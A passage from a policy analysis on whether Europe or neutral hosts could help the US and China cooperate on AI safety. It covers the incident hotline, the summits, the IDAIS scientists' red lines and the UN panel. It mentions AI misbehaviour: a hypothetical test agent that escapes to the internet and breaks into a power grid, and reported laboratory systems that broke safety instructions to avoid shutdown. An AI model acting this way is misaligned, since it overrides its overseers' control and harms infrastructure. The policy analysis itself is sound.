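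Trump said at the White House that same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

No later text has filled the gap. In the week after Bessent's interview, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The most specific commitment from Shenzhen therefore rests on one American official's description of a private conversation. That description may well be accurate,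 but a Chinese general would have no written text to consult.

At APEC Trump had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although he conceded that it had "some bad elements". This is compatible with joint guardrails, because he rejects rules made by many countries but will consider rules made by two. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying afterwards that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". This may be worse for a European broker than a flat refusal, because a president who wanted no rules might change his mind after an accident, whereas Trump appears to want some rules but see no role for third parties in making them.

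Meanwhile, the rivalry continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. This also fairly describes the position of Bessent, who told his interviewer that human control of military operations had nothing to do with competition.

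So a modest form of premise 1 holds. Both governments prefer a telephone line, a dialogue and a vague principle of human control to nothing. There is no comparable evidence that either would accept a limit on the models it builds.

### What rivals can safely discuss

Much technical work falls between setting up a hotline and limiting models. Bucknall and colleagues ask which parts of it two rivals could do together without harming themselves. They draw on simple game theory and the history of cooperation on strategic technologies, and assess four areas of AI safety research against a list of risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, or give away secrets. It might also allow sabotage, for example through a hidden weakness in software the two sides build together.

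These dangers affect some topics much more than others. Testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon requires knowledge of biological weapons, which no government wants to hand to an adversary. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods (ways to check that someone is keeping a promise about AI) and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. They acknowledge that they compare only the risks of cooperating in each area and leave the benefits for others to study, so the areas they call suitable are comparatively safe but may not be useful.

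Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange testing practices. Officials could compare how long they test a model before release, or who has to approve it, but they would probably have to withhold the test questions themselves.

Siddiqui and colleagues read 44 American and Chinese texts in their original languages, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. They labelled the risks and forms of governance discussed in each text line by line, then graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own public. This was sensible, since such declarations can reflect diplomatic politeness.

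The overlap was at least moderate on every major category of risk except privacy. Both countries were concerned about how reliable AI systems are and how much users can find out about them. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that both supported involving companies, researchers and other groups in governance.

But two governments can share a concern about reliability without agreeing on anything that would prevent a catastrophe. The study also used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the researchers settled disagreements over the grading by discussion, without formally measuring their consistency. They collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the main American texts was President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The study is therefore better evidence that talks would have had an agenda in 2024 than that the Trump administration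 would accept that agenda now.

Neither paper shows that the United States and China need a go-between. Bucknall and colleagues' own examples suggest that rivals can cooperate directly. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from avoiding an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Later, the two countries tested nuclear verification methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. They did both without a go-between, even though they were enemies with thousands of warheads aimed at each other.

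### The case against a go-between

In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) argues that the rest of the world, including Europe, is not part of the conversation. "N-2" is her term for every country except the United States and China. Nine days before the article appeared, Ursula von der Leyen had endorsed a slower pace of AI development, and eight EU members had backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. García Herrero saw no sign that either had affected the summit. She fears that the two powers will manage their own incidents and each lead their own club, while Brussels regulates products it does not make.

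García Herrero also doubts that Washington and Beijing want to slow down at all. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to pace its development. García Herrero accepts that the safety concerns are real, but notes that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while American companies were still ahead. Chinese officials also noticed this. China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a limit agreed now would stop it just as its advantages began to matter. On this view, a clever European draft would not help, because the obstacle is what the two governments want.

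Fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, were similarly gloomy a few days before the September summit. In their collection (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues 2026, *AI Safety*), Kevin Allison saw no realistic path to an AI agreement. He expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks, because the two sides mean different things by "risk" and Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. That was a good forecast, since the summit produced a hotline and a framework for talks. Elly Rostoum judged that a mid-2010s deal between the two countries to stop hacking each other had pretty much lost whatever force it once had.

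One contributor, Emily Otto, disagreed in part. She argued that both countries have an interest in keeping control of AI, since either would try frantically to stop a system whose self-improvement was leading to catastrophe. She may be right about what they would do in an emergency, but that does not mean they will agree on anything beforehand.

The sceptics' two arguments, that the powers can settle things directly and that no deal is in reach, contradict each other if applied to the same bargain, but both can be true of different ones. Perhaps Washington and Beijing can reach the easy agreements alone and nobody can help them reach the hard ones, in which case a broker would have nothing to do. Where no deal is in reach, Europeans also have little reason to worry about the two powers' private talks.

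A go-between may still be useful for arrangements that the two leaders have announced but their governments cannot yet operate. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, leaders who endorse talks without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through get "a channel rather than a process". The present arrangement also depends heavily on two men. In Shenzhen, Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Geneva talks stopped after one round and the hacking deal decayed, so it would be rash to assume that this channel will last on its own.

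This work is needed, but Americans and Chinese would have to do most of it. An outsider cannot decide which official answers the hotline at night, or give that official the authority to question an AI company. It could keep a set of agreed definitions alive when a government changes, or run exercises so that officials practise using the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two capitals need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. A third party might help them form one, but it would not be indispensable. The better case for an outsider concerns facts that neither government would believe from the other.

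### An intrusion at a power company

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and a configuration mistake gives the agent access to the open internet. The agent then enters the network of a provincial power company in China. People in both countries worry about this kind of incident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation, according to a text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

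In the first scenario, Washington and Beijing have a direct channel but no go-between. An engineer notices an unfamiliar account reading the settings of equipment that controls substations. She cuts the connection, and her superiors tell Beijing. Within a few hours, investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. They learn little from this, because criminals, intelligence officers and a runaway AI test could all use the same servers.

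Bessent describes the channel as a way for one side to warn the other. Here the American government can't give a warning because it doesn't know about the incident. The laboratory may not know either, given that Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its own intrusions. So Beijing calls first, perhaps eight hours in, with a question. The American official who answers has to contact every laboratory that might be responsible, and each has to search its records. A company could do this fairly quickly if it knew which address and hour to look for.

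By the end of the first day, with luck, a laboratory has found the run and stopped it. The American official calls back with an apology and a list of the addresses the agent used. This already helps a good deal, because the power company can block those addresses and Beijing knows somebody in Washington is dealing with the problem. But an American intelligence agency caught in the same network could tell the same story. Chinese officials spend the second day deciding whether to believe it, while engineers look for anything the agent left behind and someone in the armed forces presumably recommends a response. The laboratory's logs would help most, because they contain the agent's instructions and every command it sent. The laboratory won't want to send them to Beijing, because they also show how its best model breaks into networks. The power company has much the same objection to sending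 its records to Washington.

The two governments could agree in advance on a small team of forensic specialists, since they could not negotiate access and confidentiality in the middle of a crisis. Each laboratory would send the team a cryptographic hash of its test logs every day. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single word in the file produces a different string, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. The team would therefore hold a fingerprint of the logs without having read them.

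After Beijing's call, one specialist reads the logs at the laboratory and checks them against the fingerprint to see whether anyone has rewritten them since it was made. Another reads the power company's records in China. They then compare the two to establish whether the agent's commands reached the company's network at the times recorded in the logs, and whether the network contains anything that the logs don't account for. By the end of the second day the team could probably give a provisional answer to the first question, but the second might take weeks. Each government would receive the conclusions without seeing the other's records.

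The team can provide evidence that a telephone call cannot. An unaltered log showing instructions for a routine test would be a good sign of an accident, but not proof, because a laboratory could keep other logs out of the scheme and an intelligence agency could stage a convincing mistake. The team's work would also give Xi a respectable reason to wait, which a leader under pressure to retaliate might value as much as the evidence.

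Whether Beijing believed the team would depend partly on who was in it. Kydd's account of mediation implies that Chinese officials would discount calls for calm from an American ally. Specialists from a NATO country would therefore be at a disadvantage, and Swiss or Singaporean specialists might do better. A joint American and Chinese team could also do the job, as in the nuclear experiment, but its members would see the records that both sides want to hide.

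Either government might still refuse. Washington would see a foreign team reading a laboratory's logs as the start of international inspection, which Trump has said he will not allow. The logs might also reveal software flaws that American agencies want to keep for their own use. Chinese officials might not want outsiders to learn how badly a power company had defended itself, or to find traces of other intrusions. They might also prefer to leave the question open and use the grievance in trade talks, particularly if the same negotiators handle both subjects. A government that expects to have something to hide also has a reason not to sign, because refusing to open the logs after accepting the arrangement would look like an admission of guilt.

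## Europe as host: summits and scientists' dialogues

Attending a summit in Europe requires far less of Washington and Beijing than letting foreign specialists read their records. Britain and France each hosted one of the four global AI summits so far, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. The British and French summits are enough to check whether the two powers come when Europeans invite them and what they will sign.

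| Summit | Host | United States and China | Attention to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Both came and signed | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea | Both came; China stayed out of the governments' pledges | A large part |
| Paris, February 2025 | France | Both came; China signed, the United States refused | Very little |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Both endorsed the declaration | None in the declaration |
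| Geneva, June 2027 | Switzerland | Not yet known | "Safe use" falls under one of two priorities |

### Why Britain could invite China

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit on the dangers of frontier models, and inviting China caused a row at home. It had recently emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, though The Independent noted that he insisted he was innocent. MI5, the domestic security service, had warned that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

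Sunak went ahead. A week before the summit, he argued in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said the government could not protect the British public from AI if it excluded one of the countries that led in the technology.

*How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) credits Britain's "international convening power" with letting it act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. Some of this power came from Sunak's ability to overrule his critics without asking 26 other governments. Britain was also a close American ally, so officials in Washington had little reason to suspect its motives. The narrow subject probably helped too. Singer points out that no government wants a terrorist to get easy help with a biological weapon, or a powerful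 AI system to deceive its own developers, whichever country built the model.

The hosts still kept some distance from their Chinese guests. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended on both days, but the British did not invite them to a public meeting on the safety and security risks of AI, even though the summit was about those risks.

All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed the declaration, as did the EU. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and recognised that developers might fail to keep control of their systems. They promised only to cooperate to "identify, understand and as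 appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

The summit also produced agreements outside the declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that every country attending supported what became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Only "a number of countries", together with the companies, agreed that governments should test the next models before release, which would have committed governments to more than reading a report.

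Participants raised tougher ideas too. One was to presume a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Another was to let governments test models early in training. They also discussed official limits on how often a system may fail, and an infallible off-switch for any AI that runs critical infrastructure. They agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

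### How Paris changed the subject

The Seoul summit was smaller and kept much of the Bletchley agenda. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, reports that ten countries and the EU pledged to set up AI safety institutes like Britain's and to link them in a network. China attended but did not join the pledge. Two Chinese companies, however, joined their Western competitors in promising to identify risks, prevent them and be open about how they did so. Beijing may have been content to let companies test a commitment that did not bind the state. If so, a host that wants Chinese participation has some reason to invite companies as well as ministries.

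France then took over the series and renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit. President Macron widened the agenda to five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Torchio calls these ambitions commendable, and there is a fair case for them, since most people will encounter AI at work long before they face a threat such as an engineered pathogen. But Macron also wanted the summit to attract investors, which made catastrophic risk an awkward topic. The day before it opened, he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure.

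Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the summit, writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that companies and researchers who wanted to present their work on security threats hired rooms in hotels around the city. The organisers put discussion of Bengio's newly finished report in a back room. From the opening address onwards, delegates heard that they could dismiss existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, as science fiction. There was no obvious place to discuss the tougher ideas that participants had deferred at Bletchley Park, and Torchio finds no substantial safety commitment in the final statement.

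More than 60 participants, including China, signed that statement, but the United States and Britain refused. CEPA interprets China's signature as an attempt to improve its image as a cooperative power.

*The Times* reported during the summit that the Americans had told the organisers to leave existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations out of the statement. The published statement had "sustainable" and "planet" in its title, so the French cannot have fully met those conditions. Many people at the summit also suspected that the new administration disliked the wording on diversity and inclusion. But Vice-President JD Vance had told the delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and had attacked burdensome regulation, so it is hard to imagine him signing a stronger text on catastrophic risk either.

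Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. Its government said that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Britain may also have wanted to avoid opposing a new American president in his first month. If the official reason was the real one, Britain would have been more likely to accept a text with more about security, though the United States would not necessarily have been.

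Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that governments should handle extreme risks separately, with security experts, and leave social and environmental questions to other meetings. He thought the Americans would accept a narrow process more easily because it implied less regulation. Later events partly support him. The Trump administration agreed to an incident channel, a very narrow arrangement, but with China alone.

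### New Delhi's 92 signatures

India, the next host, got the United States and China to endorse the same document again. The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published after the New Delhi summit lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Britain is also among them.

Earlier reports gave lower totals. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of publication. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU. Most likely, governments kept joining after the summit closed.

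Iran and Israel both endorsed the declaration in the same week, as did Russia and Ukraine, so it is unlikely to require much of anyone. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". The passage closest to the concerns of Bletchley Park is a sentence about the importance of understanding "potential security aspects", next to an endorsement of voluntary measures led by industry. The rest is mostly about access to AI, skills, science and energy use.

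These are reasonable concerns for a host that wants poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also found that some people who had hoped the summit would give middle powers a way to shape the technology left with mixed feelings. For catastrophic risk, though, the American signature is less useful than the refusal in Paris, which at least showed where the administration disagreed.

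### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced at the New Delhi summit that Geneva would host the next one. It will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second priority could cover catastrophic risk, but it could also cover many easier subjects, such as labelling AI-generated pictures.

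The Swiss government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti to prepare the Geneva summit. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and she knows how to keep scientists from rival countries working on a shared project. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government says that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results, which is a sensible rule after the Paris summit.

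Swiss ministers want more than a single event. Albert Rösti, who attended the Bletchley Park and Paris summits, called Geneva "the natural home for this work" and spoke of setting up stable processes for international dialogue, as NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports. The summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, the ITU's yearly conference on practical uses of AI. That should bring a large crowd, though it may shift the agenda towards health, farming and disaster relief, as happened in New Delhi. Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, so Europe will not host again for at least two years after Geneva.

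The Swiss can still change course, since the Federal Office of Communications describes the framework as deliberately open to new developments. The intrusions of summer 2026 would give them a good excuse to put AI incidents on the agenda, but Washington might then stay away. Trump's representatives endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that imposed no obligations and refused a slightly more demanding one in Paris, so a host who wants their signature has an incentive to write another empty text.

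### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Diplomats call talks between government officials Track 1, and talks between scientists, former officials or institutes Track 2. Participants in Track 2 talks can say what their governments are not ready to say, because their statements do not commit those governments.

The best-known example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The Western participants include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Chinese participants include Andrew Yao, who like them has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The group first met in 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and met again in Beijing and then Venice in 2024. (Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places the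 first meeting at Bletchley Park, probably because the names are similar.)

In Beijing they agreed on "red lines", things no AI system should be able to do: copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice they worked out how governments might enforce these red lines, and Gardels prints their three recommendations in full.

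The central proposal is a "safety assurance framework", which would work in stages. Scientists would first agree on early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be nearing a red line. A developer whose model stayed below these thresholds would need only limited testing. If the model crossed them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the chance of harm is low, like those engineers already write in other fields where failures kill people. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, because tests cannot show everything a system will do when it interacts with users and other AI systems.

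Each country would do all of this at home, under its own authorities. That makes the scheme much easier for rivals to accept, because no Chinese official would need to examine an American model, or vice versa. Singer recommended it as an agenda for Britain and China partly for this reason. He thought it unlikely to improve China's military capabilities or reveal what Western developers could do.

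The other two recommendations are more ambitious. States would set up an international body to bring their safety authorities together. It would start with minimum measures, such as a register of advanced models and emergency plans. Later it could set standards and press states to meet them, for example by making market access depend on compliance. The scientists also wanted independent funds for research on safety and verification, which would grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. Some of the money would go to developing ways for one state to check another's claims without learning its secrets.

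Summit hosts have not taken up this wording. The Paris and New Delhi summits both came after the Venice statement, and neither produced commitments of this kind. The New Delhi text contains no red lines, model register or safety cases. The US–China incident channel resembles the scientists' request for incident reporting and contingency plans, but a government whose companies' models had just broken into other people's computers could have thought of such a channel without the Venice statement.

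The dialogues may have had more influence through their participants. Bengio attends IDAIS and also leads the governments' scientific report, so ideas can pass from one to the other without anyone copying text. This kind of influence exists in most fields, but it is very hard to prove or measure.

### What Pugwash achieved

Supporters of IDAIS compare it with the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto calling on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to warn of the danger of nuclear weapons and find ways to reduce it. About thirty of them met two years later in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the meetings continued for decades. Gardels writes that the meetings influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.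 The conference won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

This is an impressive list, but Gardels is not a detached judge, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the scientists in Venice. It is also easier to show that scientists discussed a treaty than that they caused it. The test ban came in 1963, six years after the first Pugwash meeting and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting an agreement. On Zartman's theory of ripeness, the crisis supplied the motive. The scientists were useful because they could supply technical answers once leaders were asking for them.

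AI scientists also have less influence over their governments than the physicists had. Many of the physicists had worked on state weapons programmes, and the states owned the weapons, whereas private companies own most frontier models. Gardels himself thinks control over AI has passed to "the most ambitious and least cautious". Compliance is also harder to verify, because other countries can detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion from far away, but a data centre used for a dangerous training run looks like any other busy data centre from outside.

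The precedent is even weaker as an argument for Europe. The first Pugwash conference took place in Canada, and the palazzo in Venice belongs to an institute headquartered in Los Angeles. Unofficial talks need money, visas and someone both groups trust. European governments can help with visas, but they are no better placed than others to provide the money or the trusted person.

### Switzerland, Britain, Singapore and the Vatican

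A good host has access to both the US and Chinese governments, enough expertise to draw up a useful agenda, and no strong interest in which side wins, but no candidate fully meets all three conditions.

The EU's institutions have the expertise to host talks on AI safety. The Commission's AI Office serves as the EU's safety institute and deals with the leading developers as their regulator. But the regulatory role also gives the EU an interest in how these companies behave, and the power to fine them. American officials already regard European technology rules as an attack on American business, and by early 2025 they were threatening tariffs over them. They would probably not choose the AI Office to host confidential talks about a safety failure at an American AI company.

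Switzerland is a more convenient host. It belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, and American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks in Geneva in 2024. The Swiss government has its own motives. When it first proposed a summit, it spoke of strengthening the country's position as a centre of research and innovation, and of drawing attention to international law and fundamental rights. The first aim should trouble neither country, and although the second might irritate both, a host can keep it out of a small technical meeting.

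Britain knows more about testing frontier models than any other European state. In early 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh put its technical expertise on AI security alongside that of the United States, and Singer reports that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley Park. But Britain is also a military ally of the United States. Mediation theory suggests that this need not matter to Beijing if London can influence Washington, but there has been little sign since 2023 that it can. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit statement, and Washington and Beijing made their 2026 arrangements without Britain.

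Singapore, which is outside Europe, may be the strongest candidate. RUSI notes that it has acted as a bridge between Western and Eastern powers on cybersecurity, though Ó hÉigeartaigh expects the role to be harder now. Like Britain, Singapore has an AI safety institute. In 2025 it brought together scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. This research agenda binds no government, but it is closer to the Bletchley programme than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations.

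The most unusual proposed host is the Vatican. In *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, Wiaterek suggests starting with a study week for American and Chinese researchers at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Holy See's scientific body. If that went well, the Academy could hold a regular forum, perhaps every six months, where the researchers would compare forecasts and safety concerns. In the most ambitious version, Pope Leo XIV would receive officials to negotiate a binding agreement.

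The idea has precedents. In the 1980s the Academy was a meeting place for scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain, and the Vatican helped bring about the 1984 treaty between Chile and Argentina and the 2014 opening between Cuba and the United States. The Academy's members include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Vance, a Catholic convert, has said he hopes the Pope will offer moral leadership on AI because the American government is not equipped to do so.

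Offering moral leadership is different from mediating, however, and Vance said in the same interview that he feared a pause would leave China ahead. Wiaterek also acknowledges the biggest difficulty, which is that China and the Vatican have no formal diplomatic relations. In Argentina and Cuba the Vatican was dealing with largely Catholic societies, whereas the Chinese Communist Party has no such reason to listen to a pope. A study week for scientists could still work, since it wouldn't require diplomatic recognition.

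### Attendance without commitments

Truss objected to the summits before the first one met, writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such an event. Her doubt applies just as well to the other participants, because none of the declarations includes a penalty or an inspection. The number of signatories rose from 29 to 92 while the content on catastrophic risk shrank to nothing. Before the New Delhi text came out, analysts predicted that it would contain no concrete commitments, partly because the promises at earlier summits had been so vague.

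Defenders of summits reply that this is the wrong thing to measure so early. Officials have to meet before they can trust each other, and they need common terms for a danger before they can write a rule about it. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, written just after Bletchley Park, argues that the summit laid foundations for later developments. Sunak was more triumphant in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where he said that the critics who thought China would never agree to anything had been proved wrong.

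Later declarations did not build on earlier ones, as they should have if the defenders were right. The first was the strongest on catastrophic risk, and by the fourth the shared vocabulary had disappeared. American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks six months after the Bletchley Park summit, but the timing alone does not show that the summit caused them, and the talks then stopped for two years.

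The defence is much stronger when it rests on what Britain built around the summit. Bengio's report continues, with Chinese participation. Other governments copied Britain's safety institute, and the United States came to chair the network that linked them. These survived the change of agenda in Paris because, unlike a declaration, they had staff, money and a job to do. This suggests that a host should commission something that will continue after the summit.

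Chinese and Western experts also stayed in contact when the official text was poor. Chinese specialists came to Paris and called for cooperation on AI risk, and China's new safety association included testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai. A summit gave these people a reason to travel and an acceptable way to explain the trip. This may matter more for Chinese scientists, who are likely to need official approval to meet American counterparts.

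The Geneva summit offers a way to use this opening. In the months before it, the Swiss will support a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", which governments, companies and researchers can join. One of these could be a closed meeting of about twenty professional model testers, half of them American and half Chinese. Their only task would be to answer a question the incident channel leaves open, namely how serious an AI agent's intrusion must be before one government tells the other. The testers could work through real cases, starting with those that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, and send a short list of criteria to both capitals.

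Neither government would have to read it. The US government might not let staff from its testing institute attend, and Chinese participants might have no authority to depart from an approved position. Holding the meeting in Switzerland would still be more useful than adding a 93rd signature to a text like New Delhi's.

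## Europe as drafter: United Nations bodies and common safety standards

Spain and Costa Rica ran the United Nations negotiations that set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. This was a much larger drafting job than writing criteria for reporting an intrusion, which would fit on a page. A drafter needs wording that the United States and China will both accept and keep accepting. Both accepted the wording Spain helped negotiate, but their joint acceptance did not last.

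### How Spain and Costa Rica wrote the resolution

World leaders had promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement, but had not settled how the bodies would work. As "co-facilitators", Spain and Costa Rica had to hear what other governments wanted, write a draft and keep rewriting it until nobody objected. This took months of difficult negotiation, according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025).

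Successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) excluded military AI more broadly. In the second revision, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. In the third, issued in June, it applied to the resolution itself. By July, a fourth revision also excluded military matters from all work of the panel and the dialogue.

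The final text kept that limit, which probably made the text easier for governments with military AI programmes to accept. But the limit also stops both bodies from discussing human control of nuclear weapons, or the military decisions Bessent talked about after Shenzhen. Those are the subjects on which American and Chinese leaders have come closest to a common principle.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. This means only that no government insisted on a vote, and the text contains no rules for AI developers, so Rahimi-Midani is too generous in describing the adoption as consensus among all 193 member states on how to govern AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, with at most two of any nationality. Its yearly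 report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but can't tell governments what to do about it. The dialogue lasts up to two days a year and ends with a summary by its two chairs.

### The American vote against the panel

The consensus lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly had only to appoint the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended, but the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. She called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of doubts about the Russian expert. AP (2026) called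 the result overwhelming, though 72 member states didn't vote.

The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, asked the panel's members to protect their scientific independence, whereas the Chinese delegate wanted them to treat "capacity-building", meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, as a "core issue".

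The resolution had not changed since August, and the United States had the same president. The United States objected to the UN taking up the subject at all, so a better draft could not have resolved its objection.

Two Americans and two Chinese nevertheless sit on the panel, with ten people from EU countries and one from Britain. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that risk management is falling so far behind AI capabilities that the gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

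A diplomat who wanted an agreed description of loss of control could start from those sentences and point out that American and Chinese scientists had put their names to the report. It would be a mistake to claim more than that, because the members speak for themselves and the panel does not expect each of them to endorse every point.

### What the Geneva dialogue produced

Bengio and Ressa's panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the first day of the first dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One of the two chairs was an Estonian diplomat, so Europeans were well placed to have the panel's warning included in the summary.

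The chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance did not include catastrophic risk or loss of control among their main conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divide between countries that have the technology and those that don't, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also describes a meeting about the widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else.

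European diplomats don't seem to have pushed very hard for anything different. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026), the EU diplomatic service's own account, mentions that AI can probe power grids for weaknesses, alongside concerns about children, energy use and fair pay for artists and journalists. These are all legitimate subjects for a dialogue of 163 countries, most of which will never build a frontier model. But a forum that has to interest all of those countries is a poor place to write terms for the United States and China.

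The 2027 dialogue could produce a more definite result than the Geneva summary, because its text will be negotiated. The resolution asks the dialogue's chairs to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The chairs will be the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, so no European will lead the drafting. The General Assembly may also use the review to decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue.

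China has meanwhile created an alternative, an intergovernmental body called the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Ten days after the Geneva meeting, the chair of China's AI conference issued a statement backing the agreement that establishes WAICO, which China launched that month, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

### The Security Council and the call for red lines

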